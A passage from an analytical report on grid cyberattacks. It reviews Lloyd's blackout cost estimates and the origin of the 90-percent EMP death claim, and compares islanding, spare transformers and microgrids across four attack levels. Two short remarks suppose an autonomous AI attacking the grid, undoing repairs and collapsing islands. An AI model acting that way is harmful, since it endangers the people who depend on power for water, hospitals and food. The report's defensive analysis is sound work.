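| Extreme | 100 | 4 weeks | 36,000 gigawatt-hours | $1,024 billion |

The energy figure for the mildest version looks too low. Lloyd's also converts each version into a number of full days without power for the whole region. In the middle and extreme versions, each of those days equals 2,600 gigawatt-hours of lost electricity. At that rate, the mildest version would lose about 9,800 gigawatt-hours in total. With that correction, the cost is about $25 to $28 per kilowatt-hour in all three versions.

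In the Lloyd's scenario, parts of New York City stay dark for up to two weeks, mainly because utilities won't reconnect their plants until they know what wrecked the others. Only 7 percent of the region's large generators are damaged, too few to account for such a long blackout. If investigators found the cause quickly, the cost could be much lower. Lloyd's also assumes that protective relays defeat the malware at 57 percent of the infected control rooms.

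To estimate the wider cost, the researchers assumed that areas without power lose all their exports and half their consumption and labour productivity, and that confidence drops by 5, 10 or 20 percent depending on the version. Direct losses are about $16 billion for each full day in every version, but the total rises from $64 billion a day in the mildest version to $74 billion in the extreme one. The assumed drop in confidence may account for part of that rise.

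The scenario is useful for estimating orders of magnitude, but it isn't the worst case, because nobody attacks the restoration or destroys large transformers. It also doesn't include any planned islands. It mentions deaths from heat and failed hospital generators but gives no estimate of how many.

Cost estimates like these could also lead planners to the wrong priorities. Lloyd's values a lost kilowatt-hour less for households than for industry, and reports that commercial customers would pay twice as much as industrial ones to avoid an outage. A planner who tried only to minimise such costs might restore power to offices before the homes of sick people.

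### Would most Americans die in a year-long blackout?

Some advocates of grid protection say that up to 90 percent of Americans would die if the power stayed off for a year. The claim comes from a debate about electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of energy released when a nuclear weapon explodes high above a country. An EMP can damage electronics over a wide area, and Congress set up a commission to study the threat.

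Congressman Roscoe Bartlett recalled in the Congressional Record, published by govinfo, that Commissioner Lowell Wood had compared an EMP attack to a giant time machine. At a House hearing in July 2004, Bartlett asked what would happen if such an attack set the country's technology back a century, and suggested that the population might shrink by two-thirds. Wood answered that the late nineteenth-century population had been almost ten times smaller than the current one, and that without fuel for farm machinery the country would miss the harvest and starve the next winter.

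In March 2005 Wood told a Senate hearing, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Terrorism and the EMP Threat to Homeland Security* (2005), that an EMP might kill 90 percent of Americans. His words appear in *Millions of Americans Could Die*, a National Interest article by three advocates of protection, including the commission's chairman, William Graham. At the same hearing, Wood said the commission's own estimate for an outage of more than a year was tens of millions of deaths, "perhaps a great deal more".

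The best-known exchange took place in July 2008 and is transcribed in the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009). Bartlett described an unpublished novel, *One Second After*, in which 90 percent of the population is dead after a year, and asked whether this was realistic. Graham replied, "We think that is in the correct range", and reasoned that a basically rural economy could support about 30 million people, a tenth of the population.

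Others then repeated the figure with fewer qualifications. Pry (2014), a former member of the commission's staff, told Congress that an EMP could kill "9 of 10 Americans". According to Power Magazine, former CIA director James Woolsey told senators of two estimates, which he attributed to the commission's 2008 report. In the passages that Graham, Woolsey and Pry quote from that report, the commission wrote only that "many people may ultimately die".

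The three authors are right that the claim didn't start with the novel, since Wood had used the 90 percent figure three years earlier. But the reasoning behind it is weak. People in the published exchanges compared today's population with that of a time before widespread electricity, and nobody modelled how people would die or how the government would respond. The result therefore depends on the year chosen. Using 1882 implies that 85 percent would die, while using 1922 implies two-thirds.

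Unlike people in 1882, Americans in a year-long blackout would have modern crops, medicines, vehicles and engineering knowledge, and other countries could send food and fuel. But most Americans couldn't grow their own food, and no large industrial country has ever lost all its electricity for a year. A blackout like that could plausibly kill millions, but the testimony doesn't establish that it would kill most of the population.

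The advocates' figure for a short blackout may be too low. Washington Examiner's *Warning* reports that Congress and the Pentagon received an estimate of 574 deaths from a one-day national blackout, because medical equipment would lose power, and over 200 million from a year-long one. At the death rates observed in Spain and New York, a one-day national blackout would kill about 1,200 to 3,700 people.

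The year-long scenario also requires that nobody restores much power for months. Even islands that kept only 10 percent of the load could run fuel depots, water works and some food factories. Preventing a total collapse of supplies may be the greatest benefit of islands, although a calculation of unserved energy would show only a 10 percent reduction.

### Which measures help at each level of attack

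The table applies the model to the four levels of attack described earlier, again with illustrative restoration times. Each saving assumes that utilities use only that measure.

| Level | Restoration without protection | Unserved energy (gigawatt-hours) | Saved by islands that keep 40 percent | Saved by restoring twice as fast | Saved by rerouting and spares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: opened breakers | 2 days | 2,400 | 960 | 1,200 | 0 |
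| 2: lost control computers | 6 days | 7,200 | 2,880 | 3,600 | 0 |
| 3: attacks during the repair | 14 days | 16,800 | 6,720 | 8,400 | 0 |
| 4: destroyed equipment | 14 days, with 5 percent off for a year | 59,760 | 6,720 | 7,980 | 32,160 |

Islands are most likely to work at level 1, because they can stop a cascade and their operators still have working computers, but there is also the least damage to prevent at that level. Whether the grid collapses at all matters most. If it does, tested black-start units and neighbouring grids that still have power can shorten the outage.

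At level 2, faster restoration depends mainly on crews who can run substations by hand. An island is harder to keep stable when its operators can't see voltages or send orders to power plants, so 2,880 gigawatt-hours is probably too optimistic. The inputs to check are the number of crews and the time each visit takes. Microgrids with local controls are particularly useful at this level because they can keep hospitals and waterworks running while the crews travel.

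The share of repairs that the attacker undoes matters most at level 3. A restoration that would take 7 days without interference takes 14 if crews have to redo half the work and 35 if they have to redo 80 percent. At 35 days, the loss reaches 42,000 gigawatt-hours, almost as much as from the destroyed transformers. Isolating the control network and cleaning the cranking path first are therefore worth more than extra generating capacity. Islands help only if the attacker can't bring them all down the same way.

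At level 4, the loss depends mostly on how much load the destroyed equipment supplied and how quickly crews can route power around it.

Across all four levels, the share of load behind destroyed equipment has the largest effect on unserved energy. Deaths probably depend most on how long water works, hospitals and fuel suppliers go without power. When 5 percent of customers lose power for a year, people can move away or bring in generators from the other 95 percent of the region. A two-week blackout of the whole region may do more harm, even though less energy goes unserved.

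The two inputs a capable AI would probably affect most are the share of repairs that crews must redo and the chance that one flaw brings down every island.

### Comparing benefits with costs

At $25 per kilowatt-hour, roughly the cost in the Lloyd's scenario, the most favourable islands in the model would save $294 billion in one attack. Islands that kept only 20 percent of the load and didn't speed up restoration would save $84 billion. Lloyd's considered its scenario improbable but still within the one-in-200-year range that insurers must be able to withstand. If the chance of such an attack is one in 200 each year, the islands would save the region an average of $420 million to $1.5 billion a year.

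Islands built from existing plants and lines mostly need engineering studies, control rooms and exercises. No reliable estimate of the total cost is available, but the RADICS programme, including its seven exercises, cost $118 million. There is therefore a reasonable case for planning islands even if they work only moderately well, as long as operators rarely disconnect them from the main grid by mistake.

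| Measure | Approximate cost | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Devices that stop breakers closing out of step, at all 55,000 US substations | $80 million to $660 million, before installation | Prevents damage to generators |
| 50 spare large transformers | $500 million, plus storage | Shortens outages that could last years |
| Microgrids for 10 gigawatts of critical load | $20 billion to $40 billion | Keeps essential services running if the islands fail |

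The first two are much better value. A $10 million spare that could prevent most of a year-long, 500-megawatt outage pays for itself many times over, even if the utility has only a small chance of needing it. The benefit is much smaller if crews could have routed power around the damage without it.

Microgrids for every critical load are hard to justify by the reduction in unserved energy alone, because they would supply only a tenth of demand. They are easier to justify when planners count the lives saved, especially if the first ones go to water works and hospitals that have no other backup. Utilities could cover many of the remaining sites more cheaply by installing switches that let an island supply them without supplying the whole neighbourhood.

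The model leaves out attacks that the defences would deter. Stockton argues that islands which kept key services running could make China's leaders less confident of causing panic or delaying US forces. If that halved the chance of an attack, it would also halve the expected damage. Deterrence is harder to count on against an AI acting on its own, because nobody knows what would deter it.
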